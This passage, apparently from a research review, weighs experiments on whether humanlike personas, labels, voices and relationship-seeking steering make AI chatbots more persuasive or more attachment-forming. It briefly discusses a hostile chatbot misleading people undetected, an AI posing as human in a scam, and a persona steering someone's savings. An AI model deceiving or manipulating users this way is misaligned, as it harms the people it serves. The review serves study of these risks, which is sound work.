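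In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and some may have turned to stories because facts had already failed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted persuasion with an R² of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they detected no remaining difference between AI and humans. I would be cautious about this result, because the fit rests on only 13 averages and the handicap reduced the AI's speed and word count along with its claims. Hackenburg and colleagues do not settle why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, a longer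 list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits the listener, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, the last of these is a surface cue, even though it consists of facts.

The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A hostile chatbot could therefore mislead people at length without arousing suspicion, and nothing in this experiment suggests that it would need a trusted persona to do so.

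### Real donations

The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion extended beyond opinions to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Others talked with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years, and a control group had a conversation about something else. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

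This matters for the savings example because the woman has to move money, not just change a rating. But a pound that someone has just received is very different from a person's savings. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar medium, without a voice or a face to help them.

Participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. The AI had no designed character, so a supposedly plain chatbot may supply some of the warmth that people associate with a persona. Alternatively, people who have just decided to give money may remember whoever asked for it more favorably. The researchers raise a similar concern about the ratings of persuasion tactics, and it seems to apply to warmth as well.

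### Voters and how long the effects last

Elections are a harder test, because most people already have a view of the candidates. Vargiu and Nai describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2025) in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot raised support for its candidate by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. Chatbots seem to be more persuasive on questions people have thought less about.

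Lin and colleagues looked at 27 rhetorical strategies the chatbots used, and supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals were rarer and worked less well. Discussing a candidate's policies worked better than discussing their personality. The chatbots had instructions to stay respectful, so the experiment didn't test how persuasive a rude one would be.

About a third of the effect on voters remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar share in the 2025 study, between 36% and 42%. Among participants in the 2026 study who came back after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

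So a single conversation with a plain chatbot still has a small effect half a year or more later. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but they might do so for the plain assistant as well as for Mia.

### Whether talking beats reading

A leaflet has even less of a persona than a plain chatbot because it can't reply. Comparing a conversation with a written message therefore shows to what extent influence depends on having a conversation partner at all.

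In the 2025 study, some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking with the model. Conversation moved people about 3 points more than the message with GPT-4o (a 41% gain) and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5 (52%). That difference includes the effects of everything a conversation adds, such as answers to objections, further facts and the feeling of dealing with somebody. The feeling therefore added at most three or four points here, unless some other feature of conversation made people less persuaded.

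*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a single message. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on schools. Some participants read a general message, some read a message tailored to them, and some had a six-turn argument with GPT-4. Others had a "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions and let them find their own reasons to change. Most approaches moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points. The argumentative conversation did about as well as a single message, and the motivational interview was often the least persuasive approach.

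The two results may not conflict. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. If conversation had added 41% to a message's 3-point effect, the gain would have been about 1.2 points, and they could easily have missed it. Their conversations were also shorter, lasting a few minutes at most.

The difference may also come from how much information the chatbot could add. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in every condition, which removed an advantage that a conversation might have when the chatbot is free to bring in new facts as the discussion goes on. If that explains the difference, conversation persuades mostly by delivering more relevant information, and much less because people respond socially to a partner.

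*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials in which a chatbot tried to move people towards the middle of the opinion scale. In the first, with 811 participants, GPT-4o talked with people about American support for Ukraine and reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with a "neutral" chatbot. A significant effect remained a month later. However, the neutral chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions, so some of the 20 points may come from the control group becoming more polarised.

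The second trial, on immigration, is more useful here. One group talked with the AI, and another talked with a person who could earn a $1 bonus for changing the participant's mind. A third group read a list of arguments, which the AI and the human persuaders could also use. All three reduced polarisation by roughly 10 points, with no significant differences between them. People enjoyed the AI most and felt that it best addressed their individual concerns, but neither feeling predicted a change of opinion once Walter accounted for learning and trust. Learning something new did predict a change, especially among people who trusted the source.

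These results partly support the sceptic. An enjoyable chatbot persuaded no better than a page of text, which is evidence against the idea that pleasant company is persuasive in itself. But trust was linked to persuasion, and personas are supposed to work mainly by increasing trust. Walter's analysis of enjoyment and trust is correlational, though, and people may say they trust a source because it has just convinced them.

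### A person on video, and a chatbot that claims to be human

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with the videos that campaigners use. In the first experiment, about 5,200 Americans either talked with a version of Claude about college fees for undocumented immigrants or watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The chatbot shifted opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35, and the two effects were still similar after five weeks.

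This result counts against the view that information density explains nearly all of a chatbot's persuasiveness. The teacher argued from personal experience, and his face, voice and story gave him much more of what a persona offers than a text box has. The researchers had picked the video because it had worked unusually well before, and it shows only that one real person can match one chatbot. Still, it shows that a message can have an effect of this size without a large supply of facts. In a second experiment, on three issues, ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did at least as well as a newer version of Claude.

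The chatbot in the first experiment wasn't entirely plain either. Its prompt told it to show compassion and to build rapport by being vulnerable. It also told half of the people it talked with that it was another human participant, and the rest that it was an AI. The claim made no difference to persuasion, with an uncertainty of about 0.065 scale points either way, so a human label could have added or subtracted at most about a fifth of the chatbot's total effect. A label is a weak test of a persona, for the same reason that a name is, but people in a short conversation about policy do not seem to care much who they are talking to.

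### Getting people to start talking

All of these experiments used paid participants, and most measured opinions stated minutes after a conversation. AISI doubts whether people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. Chen and colleagues tried to find out by advertising on Meta's platforms, and spent about $200 to get 55 conversations. When they offered people a dollar to talk, 73 of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

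From these figures, Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs a campaign between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. Their assumptions favor the chatbot. They assumed that it would work as well in the real world as in the survey, but that the advertisements would keep only 1% of their survey effect, the lowest figure given by any of their 12 experts. With the median expert's figure of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. A chatbot campaign would also have difficulty reaching many voters, because so few people accept the invitation to talk.

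A campaign has to pay for every conversation, but a popular assistant already has its users' attention, with or without a persona. It would still have that attention if it were misaligned or if its owner turned it against them. A persona might still bring people back more often, and it could change how they listen. The participants in the 2026 experiments did not already know whoever was persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and the woman's situation with Mia is closer to that.

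## Experiments that vary humanlike cues within one conversation

Researchers have tested how much humanlike cues add to a chatbot's influence by varying its tone, name, picture and voice, and whether it was labeled as an AI or a person. Most of these cues made little measurable difference to what people believed or whom they trusted. The exceptions were a spoken voice combined with a picture and, in one of the experiments that tested it, a false claim to be human.

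### Label and tone

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) varied the label and the tone at the same time. Each of the 955 participants described a belief and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. For 506 participants the belief was a conspiracy theory, and for the other 449 it was another claim that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. GPT-4o then used facts and evidence to argue against the belief for two rounds, and the participants rated their confidence again.

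The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Separately, they instructed the model to sound human in some conversations and to write neutrally in the rest. Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for the other claims. (These falls are 12% and 6% of participants' starting confidence, and some journalists report those percentages as points.) Neither the label, the tone, nor any combination of the two made a detectable difference.

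Some participants may not have believed that the expert was a person. When the researchers later asked for comments, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. The word "expert" is a harder problem because it suggests someone with authority, not just a human. If people defer to experts but feel less defensive with a machine, the two effects could cancel out.

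Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, quotes Boissin's caution that the result "does not mean that source effects never matter". Boissin's team plans to test sources that people distrust.

### What the null result excludes

How large a difference this experiment could have missed depends on its margin of error. If two groups have n people each, and their scores have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval around the difference between the groups extends in each direction by about

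1.96 × s × √(2/n).

Boissin and colleagues give no interval for the label or the tone. They do give one for the difference between conspiracy theories and other claims, which runs from 2.75 to 7.48 points and comes from the same people and the same regression. It implies that s was about 18.6 points. The label and the tone each split the participants into groups of roughly 478, so the margin for each cue is

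1.96 × 18.6 × √(2/478) ≈ 2.4 points.

Across both kinds of belief, confidence fell by about 7.6 points on average, so the margin of error is nearly a third of the whole effect. The paper doesn't state the measured difference, on which the interval is centred, but all the p-values were above 0.25, so that difference was at most about 1.4 points. In the worst case, a true gain of 3.8 points from a human label, half the average effect, would still fit the data. It is therefore very unlikely that either cue doubled the chatbot's influence, but either could have increased it by a quarter.

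The closest test of a persona compares a human label and human tone with an AI label and neutral tone. Each group had only about 240 people, so the margin of error is about 3.3 points.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model that leaves out the label and the tone. A Bayes factor measures how much better one model predicts the data than another. The larger model has six extra terms (the label, the tone and all their interactions), and every useless term increases the factor. If each term contributed equally, the factor would be about nine per term, which is fair but far from overwhelming evidence against each effect.

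### A human label that did matter

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used much the same procedure but got a different result. Its 554 participants, from the US and the UK, had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with two of the three groups for three rounds. One of these groups knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers told the other group they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and made this more believable by delaying the replies and running the study only in office hours. A second copy of the model rewrote the replies in a human-sounding style for both groups, so the messages shouldn't have differed systematically. The control group talked with the model about the fire service.

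Compared with the control group, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and by 13.8 points under the human label. The difference is 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2), and the ratio R is about 1.75. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would work better. It made no difference which of the three human identities the chatbot claimed.

This result is probably inflated because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, about a third of the human-label group. Suspicious people may be harder to persuade, and the researchers had no reason to remove similarly suspicious people from the AI group. If the 87 had shifted as much as the average person in the AI group, the gap between the labels would shrink to about 4 points, or to 1.7 points if they hadn't shifted at all.

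Even so, chance alone does not easily explain the difference between the two experiments. Ballot and colleagues think the topic may explain it, because people are warier of AI when the subject is health. They also suggest that attitudes to chatbots had become more negative by the time they collected their data. A less likely explanation, in their view, is that the blunt, human-sounding replies seemed odd from something that called itself an AI.

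If the topic explains the result, the Unimodel fits it better than the Elaboration Likelihood Model does, because the source still mattered to vaccine sceptics, who presumably care about COVID-19.

Other tests of labels also had mixed results. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot that claimed to be a fellow participant gained nothing from the claim. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper by Goel and colleagues (2025), which found that AI-written corrections of false claims persuaded people more under a human expert's name. They also cite a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang (2023), which found no consistent advantage for human sources over AI sources, though it was too early to include many conversations with current language models.

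A human label also differs from a humanlike persona. Mia doesn't hide that she is an AI, and the woman with the savings knows it. The experiment by Ballot and colleagues shows what an operator might gain by hiding that the user is talking to an AI, as in a romance scam. Mia's persona could have the same effect only if it led the woman to stop thinking of her as a machine.

### Motives and evidence

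Participants in the COVID-19 experiment rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. In a statistical model, perceived neutrality accounted for about 3.9 of the 5.9 points. But the researchers measured it after the conversation, so people may have rated their partner as more neutral because they had been convinced. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* provides experimental evidence that suspicion of bias makes a chatbot less persuasive. It tested warnings that a chatbot was politically biased. People who received the stronger warning rated the chatbot as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and were less willing to have such a conversation again.

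Knowing that a chatbot is meant to persuade seems to matter less. *Just the Facts* randomly assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of a debunking conversation with GPT-4. In one version, the researchers told participants that the AI was meant to change their minds. In others, they asked participants to debate it, had it keep its explanations short, or had it offer information without otherwise trying to persuade. Conspiracy beliefs fell in all of these versions. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

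In the savings example, this suggests that the woman might be protected less by knowing that her adviser is trying to sell her something than by evidence that it is biased, such as the commission.

The result from the version without counterevidence counts against the idea that pleasant, fluent conversation is persuasive in itself. GPT-4 could still use sympathy, storytelling and every other technique that doesn't need facts, but it had no measurable effect. However, GPT-4 had no developed character in that version, and participants had no relationship with it. Also, with about 160 people in each version and the same spread of scores as in the study by Boissin and colleagues, a comparison of two versions has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points from rapport.

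### Names, pictures and manner

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* tested a situation fairly close to the savings example. In it, 1,256 people asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The most humanlike version was called "David", had a photo of a man and wrote in a friendly way. The least humanlike had a code for a name, a picture of a computer and a dry, procedural style. None of these cues detectably affected trust in the chatbot's competence or goodwill.

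However, participants who saw the adviser as more humanlike trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its goodwill. The paper concludes that the cues affect trust by changing how human the adviser seems. Another possible explanation is that participants who liked the adviser rated it highly on every scale.

The experiment's cues were too weak to distinguish between these explanations. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. If the whole correlation between perceived human-likeness and trust in goodwill were causal, this increase should have raised trust in goodwill by about 0.12 points. The margin of error for such a difference is about 0.13 points, so an effect of that size would probably not have been statistically significant.

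Participants also rated how risky the recommended investment was, though none of them invested any money. Among those who knew little about finance, people who found the adviser more humanlike trusted its competence more, and through that trust they saw less risk. The drop in perceived risk was only about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of human-likeness.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* used a stronger combination of cues and measured trust by people's behavior. The most humanlike version of its chatbot had a human name such as Alex, an emoji of a person, an informal style and uneven pauses before its replies. It was warm, asked social follow-up questions and adapted to the user's manner. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and stuck to facts and tasks. After the conversation, participants played a trust game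 in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI, with real rewards at stake.

On average, people entrusted almost exactly the same amount to both versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.11 given about 600 people in each group. This is probably the best evidence that a humanlike manner alone doesn't make people trust a chatbot more. However, the conversations were about everyday subjects such as food, and the chatbot never tried to persuade anyone. A trust game also measures only whether people expect fair treatment from a partner, which is one part of deciding whether to take its advice.

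The humanlike version did get people to write more messages, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This fits the idea that a persona adds influence mainly by giving the AI more opportunities to influence people, as in the earlier arithmetic about return visits. But the humanlike chatbot also wrote more, which may have prompted some of the extra messages.

The effects also seemed to vary by country. Brazilians who talked to a more humanlike chatbot reported more trust, saw it more as a friend and were keener to use it again. Japanese participants reacted badly to the version that had the human name and informal style without the added warmth. These patterns are tentative because the paper makes 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of those would look significant by chance alone, and each group had only about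 100 people.

A smaller study in the same paper helps to explain why names and pictures have so little effect. Its 1,100 participants, from ten countries, talked with a chatbot instructed not to claim any human characteristics, and 68% still called it somewhat or completely humanlike. When asked what had made it seem human or machinelike, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view and 22% its speed. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. People apparently judge human-likeness mostly by conversational fluency, so a plain assistant already has most of its human-likeness without a name.

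Research on robots gives different results. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* cites meta-analytic evidence that human-likeness reliably increases trust in robots and other artificial agents. A body may be a much stronger cue than a name in a chat window, so experiments with voices and faces are especially interesting.

### Voice and face

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared spoken avatars with a text chatbot. First, 576 Americans chose one product from each of four same-price pairs, such as two soaps, one with less packaging. Their choices were scored from 0 to 4. Most then spent at least five minutes talking about sustainability with an AI, while a control group had no conversation. Everyone then made the four choices again.

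Four of the AIs spoke aloud and had a picture on the screen: a beluga whale, likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actress Emma Watson, and an unnamed, ordinary woman. The fifth was a text chatbot, also with an ordinary, unnamed persona. All five had the same environmental facts.

Every avatar influenced choices more than the text chatbot did, by 0.4 to 0.6 choices out of four. The text chatbot had no detectable effect compared with no conversation (0.002 choices, with an interval of about ±0.28). Because E(plain) was close to zero, the ratio R is useless here, but the difference A is clearly positive. On its face, this is the best result for the view that a persona adds influence.

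The most important comparison is between the text chatbot and the unnamed woman, because neither had a marked character. The woman gained 0.40 product choices over the chatbot (95% interval 0.10 to 0.67). The three distinctive characters gained 0.54 on average, so a character added only about 0.14 to the effect of a voice and a picture. Most of the gain therefore came with the switch from a text chatbot to a talking avatar. With roughly 95 people per group, the 0.14 is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, and the four avatars did not differ significantly from one another.

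The experiment can't show whether the voice, the picture or the act of speaking was responsible. The voice and the spoken exchange seem more likely causes, because the pictures were still images and a photo had little effect for the financial adviser David. Testing the woman's voice without a picture, and a beluga that only typed, would help to settle this.

Besides making a system seem more human, speech probably delivers more words in five minutes than typing does, and people can't skim it. The conversations also differed in content. By an automated count, 84% of the text chatbot's messages invited the user to reflect, compared with 72% of the woman's. The experiment therefore doesn't meet the condition in the formula for A that both systems say the same things.

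Greater trust in the speaker doesn't explain the voice's effect, because participants rated the unnamed woman and the text chatbot equally credible on average (4.69 out of 7) and nearly equally trustworthy. Perhaps the spoken conversation was more memorable, or people felt more pressure to choose the promoted option, having just talked aloud about packaging.

Attitudes followed a different pattern from choices. On a seven-point scale of environmental attitudes, the three distinctive characters reliably beat the text chatbot, but the unnamed woman did not. The beluga had the largest advantage over the chatbot, at 0.41 points, and beat the unnamed woman by 0.31. This is some evidence that character affects attitudes even where it adds little to an immediate choice. However, the beluga also had its own script, which described how changes in the Arctic affected its home and its pod. More than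 half of its messages contained personal testimony of this kind, compared with 10% of the unnamed woman's. A persona like this gives the AI new things to say, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the character from the effect of what it said.

About two months later, 287 participants returned and made the choices again. Only the beluga group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group, by 0.66 out of four. Its lead over the average of the other avatar groups was 0.33, which just missed significance. Participants could have had another session with the same AI in the meantime, so the follow-up results may reflect repeated contact rather than the lasting effect of one conversation.

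Other studies give less reason to expect a general advantage for voices and faces. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite *Future You* (Albrecht and colleagues, 2026), in which people met an AI version of their future selves. The text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects. They also mention a virtual reality experiment in which a visible agent strengthened people's sense that someone was present but didn't reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks.

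### Beliefs, choices and donations

The results are easier to compare in standard deviations. Some of the figures below are estimates from the published intervals and group sizes.

| What changed | Outcome | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI or "expert" label (Boissin and colleagues) | Confidence in a doubtful belief | Near 0 (±0.13) |
| AI or human label (Ballot and colleagues) | Confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | 0.30 (0.13 to 0.47) |
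| Name, style and warmth (*Humanlike AI Design*) | Points entrusted to the AI | 0.00 (±0.11) |
| Name, style and warmth (*Humanlike AI Design*) | Messages written | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.36) |
| Unnamed spoken avatar instead of text (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn) | Product choices | About 0.4 (0.1 to 0.7) |

The largest figure is for the choice where participants had the least at stake. The products in each pair had the same price, nobody bought anything, and participants had just spent five minutes hearing about packaging. Even the control group, which talked to no one, picked 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, so people's answers shifted easily. In a task like this, a slight wish to please someone who has just spoken to them could be enough to change which soap people choose.

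Beliefs about facts are different because evidence bears on them directly. Someone who thinks that a government hid a secret programme has reasons, and a chatbot can answer them one by one. Wanting to please the chatbot doesn't give the person an answer to those reasons. Cues about the source should matter more when people can't judge the evidence themselves or suspect the source of bias, and both may apply to the COVID-19 result.

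Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn also asked participants how much of a bonus they would pledge to a climate cause, and the avatars had no advantage there. None of the five AIs, including the voices that changed people's choice of soap, made a significant difference compared with no conversation. The estimates ranged from 2.3 percentage points less to 1.4 more. One reason may be that the conversations were about packaging and didn't ask for money.

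There is little earlier research on chatbots and donations. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 76 students talk to a chatbot for an animal charity. A researcher in another room typed its replies from a script. For some students the chatbot was "Benji", which had a robot avatar and claimed to love animals and to have worked for the charity for two years. For others it had no name or history. The students then said how much of a possible $10 prize they would donate. They offered no more to Benji than to the plain chatbot, and Benji made a worse impression overall, particularly when it used statistics to make its case.

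But this experiment could hardly have found a benefit. The average donation was $8.66, and 82% of the students offered the full $10. Even if Benji had persuaded everyone to give everything, the average would have risen by only $1.34, about the margin of error with 38 people in each group. The poor impression Benji made is more informative, since a robot that claims two years of work at an animal shelter may have sounded false. Other donation studies that Novozhilova and colleagues cite had mixed results. Shi and colleagues (2020) found that people were more willing to give to a chatbot with a human name, while Zhou and colleagues (2022) found that humanlike language made people less willing.

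The woman's decision about her savings depends on facts about the fund that she may not be able to check, and a mistake would cost her far more than buying the wrong soap. If people resist a friendly voice because of the cost, Mia's voice should help the sale less than it helped the low-packaging products. If a source gets its influence from people's inability to check the facts, Mia could be more persuasive about the fund than the AI "expert" was about conspiracy theories. An experiment could test these two explanations separately by having the same persona and the same plain chatbot recommend cheap and expensive actions, with reasons that are easy to check for some participants and hard to check for others.

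## Trials of relationship-seeking AI over several weeks

Experiments with a single conversation found mostly small effects, but the participants had never used the chatbot before, so these results can't show how much influence a chatbot would have on someone who had talked to it every evening for a year. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested four weeks of contact with relationship-seeking AI, meaning a model that behaves as if it is trying to form a social bond, for example by voicing emotion, claiming to have lived through something or showing an interest in the user's life. People became more attached to this model than to a colder version of it, but it is still unknown whether they also became easier to influence.

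### Setting the dose

Most experimenters create a persona by giving a model written instructions. Kirk and colleagues altered the model's internal calculations instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The researchers trained one further list of numbers, a "steering vector", to add to the activations at a middle layer. If h stands for the original activations and v for the vector, the steered model works with

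h + λv

in place of h. The multiplier λ sets the dose. At λ = 1 the model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, is warm and talks about itself. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as usual.

The researchers found v using about 16,000 pairs of replies. Each pair had one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Training adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more probable and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more probable. In a calibration study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed about as coherent.

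Participants also can't easily change a steered model's manner by asking. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. This stability helps keep two versions of a chatbot from growing more alike during a long trial.

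### Attachment after four weeks

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults. Each talked with one of five versions of the model (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also assigned people at random to discuss either personal and emotional subjects or UK policy. For half of the participants, the model could remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

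The researchers' main measure of attachment was separation distress, or how far people agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. It was 6.0 points higher on a 100-point scale with the two relationship-seeking versions than with the two relationship-avoiding ones. The table shows some of the other differences between these versions, alongside the differences between emotional and political topics.

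| Outcome, 0–100 scale | Relationship-seeking AI instead of relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional topics instead of political ones |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal things | +2.5 | +6.7 |
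| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

The first column probably overstates how much a persona adds to a plain assistant, because half of the comparison is with a model the researchers had made unusually cold. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the trial, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

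More warmth didn't always produce more attachment. Engagement, attachment and the sense of having a friend all peaked at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, except that the cause is excessive emotion rather than an almost human face. They also scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their own model at a λ of about 0.28, so an operator who wants attached users may not need to change a typical assistant very much. Scores had been rising by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale, so newer models may be closer to the peak.

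People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less as the weeks passed. These versions were 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Separation distress rose with every version, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" increasing while "liking" declines, as can happen in addiction. However, most of the rise in distress came in the last week, so it may partly reflect that participants were about to lose access to the model.

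The researchers also looked for this pattern in individuals and found that, across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics. The classification depends only on whether a person's trends pointed up or down, so it includes people whose feelings hardly changed. Still, an average can hide an uneven effect like this, and the effect appeared in a sample of the general public, which presumably includes few people as devoted as those who campaign to keep a favourite model.

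These figures are all self-reported. To measure behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra, unpaid time. About 44% did so, and the rate was highest at a moderate dose. But many users of the coldest version also said goodbye, and on average the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ detectably.

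The persona also changed what people believed about AI in general. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people rated AI assistants 11.0 points higher on seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher on really being conscious and having feelings, though most still thought AI isn't conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on the second measure a month later (0.9 points). The change in belief is small, but it could make guilt a stronger channel of influence.

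### The persona and the topic

Discussing emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as the persona did (2.7 points). Judging by the published intervals for similar measures, the persona's effect is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way and could be close to zero. The effect of emotional topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

This seems to favour the sceptic, because reliance is the outcome in the table closest to influence, and a plain assistant can discuss a divorce as well as Mia can. But part of the 8.6 points may only reflect how much opportunity people had to act on advice. The measure combines two statements, that the person wished to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and that they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Someone talking about their marriage is more likely to get advice they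 can try the same evening than someone debating tax policy.

The researchers chose the topic, which separated its effect from the persona's. Outside a trial, a friendly persona may be what gets people to talk about their marriage, in which case some of the topic's effect would be due to the persona. The fixed timetable also excluded any effect of return visits, although the 5.8-point rise in plans to seek AI companionship suggests that a persona might bring people back more often.

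Giving the model a memory had little effect on most outcomes, even though participants noticed it. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI gains power over a person through long acquaintance mainly by learning about them, though it comes from only a month of short chats. Relationship-seeking versions without a memory also seemed 13.2 points more personalised than they were, so people may feel known by a persona even when it has no memory of past chats.

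### Attachment is not yet influence

None of these results shows that attached participants were easier to persuade. The woman's sadness when Mia signs off would put her savings at risk only if it changed what she did with them. Participants also judged the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others, which suggests that they could grow attached to an AI without finding it more useful.

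Kirk and colleagues collected data on influence. Once a week, participants talked with the AI about moral dilemmas, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to continue with the study. In the policy conversations, the AI always argued for the policy, and participants rated their support before and after. The paper leaves the results of the weekly tasks for a separate manuscript and gives none for policy support, so the persona's effect on persuasion in this trial is unreported.

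The policy ratings could provide a good test. About 400 people discussed policy with a relationship-seeking version and about 400 with a relationship-avoiding one. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error after one session each is

1.96 × 20 × √(2/400) ≈ 2.8 points,

and with up to 20 sessions per person it should be smaller. A difference that was absent in the first week but clear in the fourth would be strong evidence that attachment adds influence. No difference at all would count for the sceptic, at least for political opinions and for a bond that is a month old.

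Most evidence linking closeness to influence is correlational. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), each extra point of closeness people felt to a charity chatbot went with about €1 more in donations, but generous people may simply report feeling closer to it. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's research, Gausen treats relationship-seeking and persuasion as separate capabilities. She suggests that an AI could use its rapport with someone to persuade them more effectively, but presents no measurement of this.

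### Text and voice over four weeks

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some typed, some talked to a version with a neutral voice, and some talked to a version with a more expressive voice. The researchers measured participants' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

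An early version of the paper reported that people who used voice ended up somewhat less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, unless they used it heavily. The revised version of October 2025 reports no significant effect of text, voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. Neither result supports the idea that a humanlike voice creates dependence within a month. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up worse off, whichever version of the chatbot they had, but this may be partly because lonely people have more reason to talk to it.

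By contrast, the spoken avatars changed people's choice of soap after five minutes. The two results are compatible, since a voice could affect an immediate choice without creating a bond. But the four-week trial included no attempts to persuade participants, so it can't show whether the avatars' advantage would last.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

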